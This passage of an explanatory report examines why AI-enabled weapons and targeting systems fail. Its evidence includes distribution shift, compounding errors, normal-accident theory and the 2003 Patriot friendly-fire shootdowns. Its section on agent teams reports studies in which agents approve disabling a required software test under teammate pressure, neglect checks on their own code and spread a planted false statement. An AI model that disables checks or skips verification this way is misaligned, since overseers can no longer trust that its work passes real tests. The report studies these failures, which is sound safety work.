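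Combined changes could be much worse than either change alone. With one pair of static shifts, π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time under the first and 92.5% under the second. If the two caused failures independently, it should have succeeded about 65% of the time under both together. It succeeded only 12.5% of the time, and the four other models in this test scored between 9.2% and 12.9%. The test had eight tasks, and 12.5% is exactly one in eight, so the combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any of these models. Either way, testing a detector in snow and smoke on separate days could badly overstate how well it will work when both are present.

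### Training on more varied scenarios

If narrow training causes much of the trouble, broader training should help. *Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) tested this with simulated wildfires. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a coordinator, a program that gives each of ten firefighting aircraft a new tactic every ten minutes. One version trained on fires in Palisades, a coastal town in California, and another on fires in a harder scenario in the Pyrenees mountains. A third trained on both, with the same total number of practice fires.

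The coordinator trained only on Palisades contained 98.1% of the test fires there and 6.2% in the Pyrenees. Most of this 92-point drop occurred because the Pyrenees fires were harder to contain. Aircraft that followed random tactics contained 87.9% of the fires in Palisades and 5.5% in the Pyrenees, and even the coordinator trained in the Pyrenees contained only 15.5% there. Training in the wrong place therefore accounted for about 9 points of the drop. Reports of a model's decline on the battlefield should include the same kind of comparison, which was missing from the Air Force's 25% figure.

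The researchers also scored each mission from −1 to 1, where 1 means almost no damage and a negative score means that the fire escaped the area. They added a third place, the Greek island of Salamis, which none of the coordinators had seen in training:

| How the program chose tactics | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis (new to all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
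| Trained on Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

Varied training did not reduce performance in the familiar scenarios and gave the best result in the new one. Training on the hard scenario alone gave most of the same benefit. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades was too easy for the coordinator to learn much from, since almost any tactic worked there. On Salamis, the coordinator trained only on Palisades did worse than random tactics.

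Variety within a single place mattered too. A coordinator that always practised on a fire starting at the same point in the Pyrenees scored 0.927 on that fire, but −0.069 when the starting point varied. The order of training also mattered. With the same number of practice fires, training on all the Palisades fires first gave an average score of 0.467 across the two places, compared with 0.495 for mixed training and 0.480 for training on the Pyrenees alone. Training on the second place may have partly erased what the coordinator had learned from the first. Armies that retrain a model for each new theatre in turn could face the same problem.

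Broader training still left a large gap when the weather changed. The researchers made Palisades 5°C hotter, lowered the humidity by 10 percentage points and increased the wind by 20%. The score of the coordinator with the most varied training fell from 0.973 to 0.380. That was well above the fixed rule's 0.148, and some of these fires were probably too severe for any ten aircraft to control. But a commander who had relied on the earlier score would have been badly surprised. The simulation was also easier than a real emergency, let alone a war, because the program always had perfect information and the aircraft always followed its orders.

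The robot tests suggest that varied training helps mainly with the kinds of change it includes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes giving π0.5 extra training on five kinds of change, using ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks. On other tasks with the same five kinds of change, the model's average success rate then rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of that gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With an altered camera, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

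Another comparison in the same paper is less encouraging. One version of a model called OpenVLA-OFT had received extra training on data from an earlier robustness benchmark. Under the new static shifts it averaged 59.2%, while two versions without that data averaged 58.9% and 59.3%. Training for one set of changed conditions made no visible difference when the conditions changed in other ways. Simulation makes it easy to vary the training conditions, but designers still have to guess which variations will matter.

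### Larger models

In *WARBENCH*, the large commercial models did far better than the small ones that could run on a laptop. With complete information, the three small models scored between 0.17 and 0.22, while Opus scored 0.84. Large models also lost a smaller share of their scores as conditions worsened. When 40% of the facts were contradictory, Opus lost 43% of its original score, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 65%, falling from 0.17 to 0.06. The models also differ in ways other than size, including their training, so size may not fully explain these gaps.

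Five of the nine models could use extra computing to work through a problem in writing before they answered, which raised their scores slightly, by an average of 0.02. The test used the complete scenarios, so it doesn't show whether such reasoning helps a model notice contradictions.

A drone that has lost its radio link can't use the largest models and has to rely on one small enough to carry. Engineers often shrink models for small devices by storing their numbers less precisely. Li and colleagues found that cutting the precision from 16 bits to 4 lowered the score of one small model, Phi-3 Mini, from 0.22 to 0.12. The compressed model still took an average of 18 seconds to reach a decision on a powerful gaming laptop, while the researchers' limit was five. Larger models are therefore much less of a remedy for weapons that have to carry their own. These scores don't carry over to a small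 model that only recognises vehicles, because that is an easier job than drafting battle plans.

### Retraining during a war

Armed forces can also wait for the new conditions to appear and then retrain their models. After Maven's failure in Ukraine, US staff collected satellite images of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and pressed the companies that supplied the algorithms for better versions. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes an effort to retrain the algorithms overnight. She told The Wire China that detection scores began to recover, though this took time.

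By May 2022, about three months after the invasion began, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help. Kraus reports 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. These numbers show that the system had become useful, but they don't measure its accuracy, because they leave out the targets it missed and the false detections that staff rejected. In another review of Manson's book, Saul David writes that upgrades a year later helped the Ukrainians identify mobile missile launchers and several types of radar.

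This was a favourable case for retraining because the tanks stood in a line, satellites could photograph them, and the United States was not under attack. Retraining was still expensive. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and only about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms remained for use in Ukraine. Manson told The Wire China that the US agency that oversees part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. She also said that a delay matters most in the opening days of a war, when a model is least likely to have seen the enemy's equipment in that terrain.

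Preparing in advance can shorten the delay. In 2023, the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson says accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data. A drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera, so a second lens might help that boat more than many more images of destroyers.

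Models also need continual retraining. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) looked at software that detects network intrusions and malware. Both tasks suffer from distribution shift, and the age of the data matters as well as its quality. If only recent examples are useful, engineers have fewer to train on, which limits how good the model can become.

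Steier and colleagues recommend dividing a dataset into segments to estimate how fast its value decays, and therefore how long a model will last before it needs complete retraining. For example, a detector that starts at 95%, loses 3 points a month and becomes unacceptable below 80% has a shelf life of five months. They also recommend standard statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of data. Both methods suit gradual change better than sudden change. A five-month shelf life calculated over the summer, for instance, would not have accounted for a sudden drop in performance at the first snow.

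### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Drones can withstand jamming by guiding themselves, but many in Ukraine instead trail a fibre-optic cable back to the operator. Manson says planners don't expect cables to work in a war over Taiwan, which is one reason for American interest in autonomy.

The difficulty of the AI's job depends on how much the pilot has already done. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target and the software only has to keep tracking it for the last seconds. A drone that must fly to an area, find a target and decide to attack has to recognise objects in whatever conditions it meets there. Manson told Bateman that this technology is much harder than the kind of drones in use in Ukraine, and that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones designed for it. Her reasons included late delivery of the algorithms and the difficulty of fitting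 them to many different drones. Steckler reached a similar judgement about drone autonomy, based partly on interviews with experts in the Ukrainian armed forces.

Hit rates would be more informative than general judgements, but they need careful reading, especially when they come from a manufacturer. If soldiers launch 100 drones, 50 get close enough for the software to lock on to a target, and 40 of those hit, the company can truthfully advertise a hit rate of 80%, while the soldiers see 40%. If the same soldiers had hit 20 targets in 100 launches with older drones, the improvement could be due to machine vision, or to clearer weather, weaker jamming or more practice. To find the cause, someone would have to fly both types of drone with similar crews against similar targets on the same days, and count every launch. The accounts from Manson and Steckler are independent of the manufacturers,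 but they rest largely on interviews and can't replace such a count.

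## Why does a more complex system have more ways to fail?

An AI-guided weapon can be more complex because it has a larger model, more parts, or a longer or more varied task. A larger model often makes fewer mistakes, while extra parts and steps can add errors or remove them.

### Larger models

Engineers find it harder to trace an answer through a billion adjustable numbers than through a thousand. That makes mistakes harder to explain, but not necessarily more common. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of common words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept the total right for many more turns.

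Making a model larger doesn't prevent every failure, and it made almost no difference in the earlier test with cars on mismatched backgrounds. But an army choosing between two trained models has little reason to prefer the smaller one just because it is simpler. Simplicity is a better reason to choose a short list of if-then rules, because engineers can sometimes check every case.

### Longer tasks

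If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that ten steps in a row are all right is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. For 100 steps it is 36.6%. In general, t steps that each succeed with probability p all succeed with probability p^t. Sinha and colleagues rearrange this to find the length H at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a task needs a 50% chance of success, a model that is 99% accurate per step can manage about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can manage about 693. That improvement of less than one percentage point would be hard to detect in a short test, but it allows a task ten times as long.

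The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Real systems often violate these assumptions. Suppose ten programs handle the same picture in turn, and each fails on 1% of pictures. The chain works 99% of the time if they all fail on the same blurred pictures, but only 90% if no two fail on the same picture. The figure for independent errors, 90.4%, is close to this worst case.

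One error can also make the next more likely. In the running-total test, accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when the record was flawless, and it fell further as they added wrong answers. Wrong answers in the record also reduced the accuracy of larger models, but not of models that reason in writing before they answer. One of these reasoning models, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The step counts are for 2025 models and are out of date.

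A more varied task creates a different problem by giving testers more to cover. Adding three conditions to the earlier battlefield example would raise the number of combinations from 128 to 1,024.

Long tasks may also change the kind of mistake a model makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

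error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers calculated variance as a share of the total error. If two models each have an error of 0.10, and variance accounts for 0.02 in the first and 0.08 in the second, the shares are 20% and 80%. Both models are equally accurate, but the second model's mistakes are much harder to predict.

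Hägele and colleagues tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, software repair and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still much less consistent, although accuracy was about the same. This is evidence that errors become less predictable as tasks lengthen, but it doesn't show that they become more frequent.

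In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. The share of errors due to variance fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

Inconsistent errors are hard to find in testing, because a fault may appear in one run and not the next. They are easier to reduce, though, since averaging independent attempts divides the variance by their number. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used repetition to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves and can be spoiled by one wrong move. The system gave each move to a separate language model call, repeated the call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, and discarded responses whose form suggested faulty reasoning.

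If a single call is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the vote is right with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each call is 99% accurate, requiring a lead of three votes gives the system about a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. The system completed the puzzle without an error using a fairly small model, so long tasks don't have to be unreliable.

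But the method works only if the steps are small enough that the right answer is the most likely one. If a model is right only 40% of the time, requiring a four-vote lead lowers its chance of being right to 16.5%. The puzzle also has fixed rules, and its designers knew in advance how to divide it into steps. As Hägele and colleagues point out, actions in the world often can't be undone, so a system can't always try several and average the results. For example, a drone can't undo an attack, although it can compare ten readings of an image beforehand.

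### More parts

A system with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts that could affect each other, and a system with twenty has 190. In general, n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The number of groups of three grows faster, from 120 to 1,140.

These are counts of possible interactions, most of which will never cause trouble. If one of the ten parts is a central computer that connects the others, the system needs only nine links. But parts can affect one another without a planned link, through a shared clock, power supply or radio channel, or through the weather. In the earlier example of the strike on the crossroads, jamming delayed a message and the targeting software then stamped it with the wrong time, a danger that a diagram of the data links would not have shown.

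An extra part can help a system, but if it adds a step that must go right, it also adds a way to fail. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running programs. When agents split a task, the additional agents provide no redundancy, because every piece has to be right.

A backup can help a great deal, but it helps less when the same conditions make both systems fail. If two detectors each miss 5% of vehicles, and their misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But if 5% of vehicles stand in snow, and snow makes both detectors miss the same vehicle 60% of the time, then snow alone causes both to miss 3% of all vehicles (0.05 × 0.60), twelve times the earlier figure.

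Testing each detector alone might not reveal the difference. If each misses 60% of vehicles in snow and 2.1% elsewhere, its overall miss rate is still 5%. The army would have to test the pair together in snow to learn that the second detector adds little there. Two models trained on the same summer footage are likely to share this weakness.

Even a good backup makes one kind of error more common. If each detector also raises a false alarm on 5% of empty scenes, the errors are independent, and the system reacts when either detector does, the false alarm rate rises to 9.75%. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 0.25% but raises misses from 5% to 9.75%, so a weapon's designers have to decide which error is worse.

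In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant had 13 backup generators behind 30-foot flood walls. In 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power and sent waves more than 40 feet high over the walls, disabling 12 of the generators. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) uses this case to show that having many backups doesn't make them independent.

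### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Scharre's account, a seal leaked, and the moisture got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water got through. A repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have alerted the operators to the closed valve. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. That valve's indicator light also failed, and a third of the cooling water in the core escaped.

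All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Each fault was minor, and Perrow wrote that the essence of the accident was "the interaction of multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence".

Perrow's theory combines interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see, as the seal affected the pumps. Tight coupling means the links between parts are so fast or rigid that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Complexity requires people on the spot who can work out what is happening, but tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, and Perrow thought an organisation could not fully provide both.

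Safeguards may not solve the problem, because each one adds parts and connections. The relief valve at Three Mile Island and its indicator light were both safeguards. A backup can also encourage people to take more risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, officials were reassured by a second rubber seal behind the first, but the two failed together.

Perrow concluded that serious accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable if the systems run for long enough. Simple arithmetic partly supports this. If each encounter has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a million encounters is 63%. But if the chance per encounter is one in a billion, that figure falls to 0.1%, and the system may be retired before an accident happens. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites this objection to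 claims of inevitability. Designers therefore need to know the accident rate, which Perrow's theory doesn't provide.

### Scharre on autonomous weapons

Scharre applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons. He assumes that an autonomous weapon works properly in most conditions and compares it with a similar one that needs a person's approval for each attack. He says the damage from a fault depends on the task, the surroundings and the time before someone can correct it. Stopping for approval gives the operator a chance to notice the fault between attacks. Without that pause, the autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

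He also warns that every weapon of the same type could have the same fault. People make mistakes too, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same one at once. Suppose an army has 1,000 weapons, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one weapon fails each day. If one condition triggers them all, the average is the same, but no weapons fail on most days and the whole fleet fails on about one day in 1,000, which could cause a catastrophe that the independent failures could not.

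This is a good argument about the worst case, but it doesn't show that autonomous weapons will have more accidents. Limits on area, time and ammunition can also reduce the damage. Human approval doesn't prevent every accident. People approved or enabled the engagements in which American Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, though Scharre notes that they could halt the system afterwards. If a targeting tool sends the same error to many hurried officers, it could remove much of the protection he sees in different people making different decisions.

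Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, go further and argue that a normal accident involving AI is only a matter of time. They expect systems to become more tightly coupled as more algorithms interact directly. This is a forecast, and how likely it is to come true depends on how engineers build those connections.

### Can design and discipline prevent normal accidents?

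Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts that complexity makes design errors harder to find. But in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that Perrow was wrong to treat accidents as normal for whole industries. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining and oil refining, which he rated as less complex or less tightly coupled, have worse records. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

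Engineers can also choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the handovers between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Leveson and colleagues consider redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the design, loosen the coupling or add interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. In the crossroads example, the software could keep the time of the original sighting and stop offering a strike on a moving target five minutes after that sighting. This would help more than a second detector, which would have confirmed the same truck at 10:00.

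Some accidents happen even though every part works as specified. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced brief false signals. Engineers had told the software team that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the program shut off the engines and the lander crashed. More reliable legs or software would not have helped, because both already met their specifications. Leveson and colleagues therefore treat safety as a property of the whole system, which reliable parts do not guarantee. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that many approaches to AI safety confuse safety with making the product work better.

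For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, which seemed to escape Perrow's prediction. Young crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck, and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months or so. Yet the ships performed very well, which the researchers attributed to constant training, experienced petty officers who move between ships, and a culture in which people question procedures. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop flight operations if something looks wrong, and isn't punished for a false alarm.

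This is evidence that organisations can manage complexity, but it may not apply to AI in combat. Leveson and colleagues point out that the researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather, and that carrier technology changes slowly. A sailor can safely wave off a landing because the aircraft can usually go round again, but an air defence crew that holds fire could let a missile through. Reliability also depended on practice. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation period by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

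### What learned components add

The engineers of the Mars Polar Lander could, in principle, have found their error by comparing a list of the signals the legs produced with a description of how the software interpreted them. No comparable document describes how a trained model behaves. Its developers can specify the training data, the output format and the score it must reach, but they can't work out from these how it will respond to a snow-covered truck or a cracked lens. Engineers who connect the model to other software have to discover much of its behaviour by testing it.

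Trained components can also depend on the particular way other components produce their outputs. Suppose a detector gives each possible vehicle a confidence score, and a second program passes on everything above 0.8. On a typical day, 100 objects exceed the threshold, of which 90 are vehicles and 10 are not. Engineers then install a better detector, whose 100 highest-scoring objects include 95 vehicles. But it gives higher scores in general, so 200 objects now exceed 0.8, and 60 of them are not vehicles. The system passes on six times as many false targets, even though the new detector ranks objects better and the second program is unchanged.

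An engineer could fix this threshold by adjusting one number. But if the second program is also a trained model, it may have learned to depend on hundreds of the old detector's quirks, and nobody has a list of them. Changing a camera or a map can cause the same problem. Engineers therefore need to retest the whole system after each change, not just the part they replaced.

Systems that keep adjusting themselves can fail even when nothing in them has been replaced. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a problem called bursting in adaptive controllers, which estimate the properties of a machine while they run it. During a long calm period, the controller's data varies too little to keep its estimates accurate, and they drift. The machine seems stable during this time, so an operator watching it would have no warning before it suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides more varied data,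 which allows the estimates to recover and the machine to settle.

### Teams of AI agents

Recent experiments with teams of language-model agents test whether systems with more parts make more errors. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which single agents and teams of nine wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, which could not contact one another. All nine used the same model.

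The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. That came to $108,000, which was over the $100,000 limit for the whole group. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents would sacrifice. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams than for software written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

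Another model read the records of each run to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to attempt a repair when they did notice. The average gap across the five models tested was about 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues took these three behaviours into account. The model that read the records knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations.

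The results varied a lot by task. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The three behaviours also explained less of the difference. An army could not have predicted the results on one task from the results on the other. The study covered only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as the right one.

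Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap in responsibility. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and make one agent responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. A weapon whose detector, network and targeting software come from different contractors could have a similar gap, though the study didn't test this.

Reviewers can fail in other ways too. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in one agent's instructions and tracked how it spread through six systems for organising agents. In five of the six, including some with reviewers, every agent eventually adopted the statement. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 approved a request to disable a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when at least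 four teammates backed the request. But two other models, Astra and Sol, checked the logs of all sixteen teammates in every run, so larger teams don't always mean weaker checks.

Teams can also do much better than single agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with equal computing budgets. How well a team's structure suited the task mattered more than how many agents it had. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate pieces, and up to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on the last. Errors in the agents' working records grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked without checking one another, but by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work.

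The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that larger models make such teams more tightly coupled because they agree more readily with confident answers from other agents. If so, a better model could work less well in a team. The results of Srinivasan and colleagues give this mixed support, since their most capable model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other.

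### Decisions made years before the accident

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that debates about normal accidents and reliable organisations pay too little attention to how armed forces buy software. The US military has traditionally used a waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and soldiers try it near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributes 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage. An engineering psychologist who tested an early Patriot control panel recalled that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings", but the Army still fielded the panel.

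In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer lost timing precision the longer it ran. The developers knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't foresee that anyone would run the system for so long without restarting it, although the soldiers who used it could have told them that this happened.

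Ding examines three sets of accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and traces much of the failure to poor communication between users and developers. He deliberately chose accidents that other writers had attributed to complexity or poor training, which makes them a harder test of his theory. But his cases are all American, and there are too few to show what share of military accidents poor communication causes. Ding also grants that one of the 2003 shootdowns, in which Patriot radars working close together produced a false missile track, fits Perrow's theory best. The explanations can overlap, because a poor development process can produce a needlessly complex system.

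Ding recommends building software in short cycles, with users involved from the start. His fourth case, the software the US Air Force used during the 2021 Kabul airlift, suggests that this can reduce risk. For AI, frequent updates would help models keep up with a changing war, as Maven's updates did in Ukraine. But each update can change how the model works with everything connected to it, so faster development requires faster testing of the whole system.

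## What happened when complex weapon and targeting systems failed in war?

Investigators have reconstructed some failures of automated weapons almost minute by minute. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down another in 2024. Both systems ran on rules that engineers had written, not on trained models. US forces were using targeting software that includes trained models when a missile strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026. Much less is certain about that strike because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

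### A jet mistaken for a missile

The US Army sent Patriot batteries to the Iraq war in 2003 to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

Late on 22 March, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) reconstructs what happened from the Royal Air Force inquiry. One jet was not responding to IFF signals, the coded radio exchange by which friendly aircraft identify themselves. Its crew did not know. The IFF equipment had passed a ground check, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The inquiry concluded that the equipment had most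 likely lost power, a fault that might not have triggered a cockpit warning.

The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. Without a data link, they could not see the wider picture of where aircraft were. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simple IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used, and the board thought the missing link had probably made those codes harder to get. Their only electronic means of recognising friendly aircraft was therefore Mode 4, an encrypted signal.

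As the Tornado came down to land, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms. They fired, and both airmen died. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer might have reclassified the jet.

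Most of these problems were foreseeable individually. Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the Army did not cover it in operators' training. Nobody had prepared for a jet with failed IFF to make a normal approach near a battery that was largely cut off. Procedures existed for aircraft without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew about the fault.

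The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, of which only the missile criteria directly concerned Patriot's software. McCarthy holds that the wrong classification and the failure to recognise the jet as friendly were each directly responsible, and correcting either would probably have saved the jet. When an accident needs several conditions at once, giving one of them a percentage of the blame, such as one-eighth for the software, has no clear meaning. The board found no fault with the soldiers who fired.

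Patriot's criteria were broad because batteries around the world have to recognise many types of missile. This breadth made more friendly flight paths look hostile, whereas in the wildfire experiments more varied training helped a program cope with a new place. The board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to fit the missiles it knew were in the Iraqi theatre.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

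John Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the company had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have had few friendly aircraft to hit at that height, but Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and identification is harder.

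Over Iraq, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending. The base rate (how common a class is among everything a system encounters) was about one missile for every 4,600 friendly flights.

Suppose that Patriot recognises every real missile and mislabels just one friendly flight in 10,000. It would raise 41,000 × 0.0001, or about four, false alarms beside the nine real ones. The chance that any one alarm is real would be

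9 / (9 + 4.1) = 69%

Almost a third of the alarms would be friendly aircraft, even though the system handles 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. The result depends heavily on the error rate:

| Friendly flights mislabelled | False alarms | Real missiles | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 96% |
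| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 9 | 99.5% |

For 99 alarms in 100 to be real, the system could mislabel no more than about one friendly flight in 450,000.

These figures are only rough, because not every sortie passed a Patriot. If a quarter of them did, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about one false alarm instead of four. But a flight could also pass several batteries, any of which could raise a false alarm. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units, so 41,000 flights allowed up to 2.5 million encounters between a flight and a unit. The Defense Science Board therefore put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, and with that many, even very rare errors are likely to occur.

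US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft. That is 18%, but with so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

Long periods without a real attack also make crews less alert. After the war, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

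The automation also had benefits. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A system that waited longer before firing might not have shot down the Tornado, but it might have let a missile through.

### How a precaution led to the F/A-18 shootdown

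After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready.

Later in the campaign, a Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which has its own seeker and destroys a target by hitting it, found no ballistic missile and hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

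According to official summaries, Patriot classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's later account, the computer had classified a false track that matched no real object, and the interceptor found the jet by itself. If he is right, the base-rate calculation fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. More friendly flights do not create more false tracks of this kind, though they do make an interceptor without a target more likely to find an aircraft.

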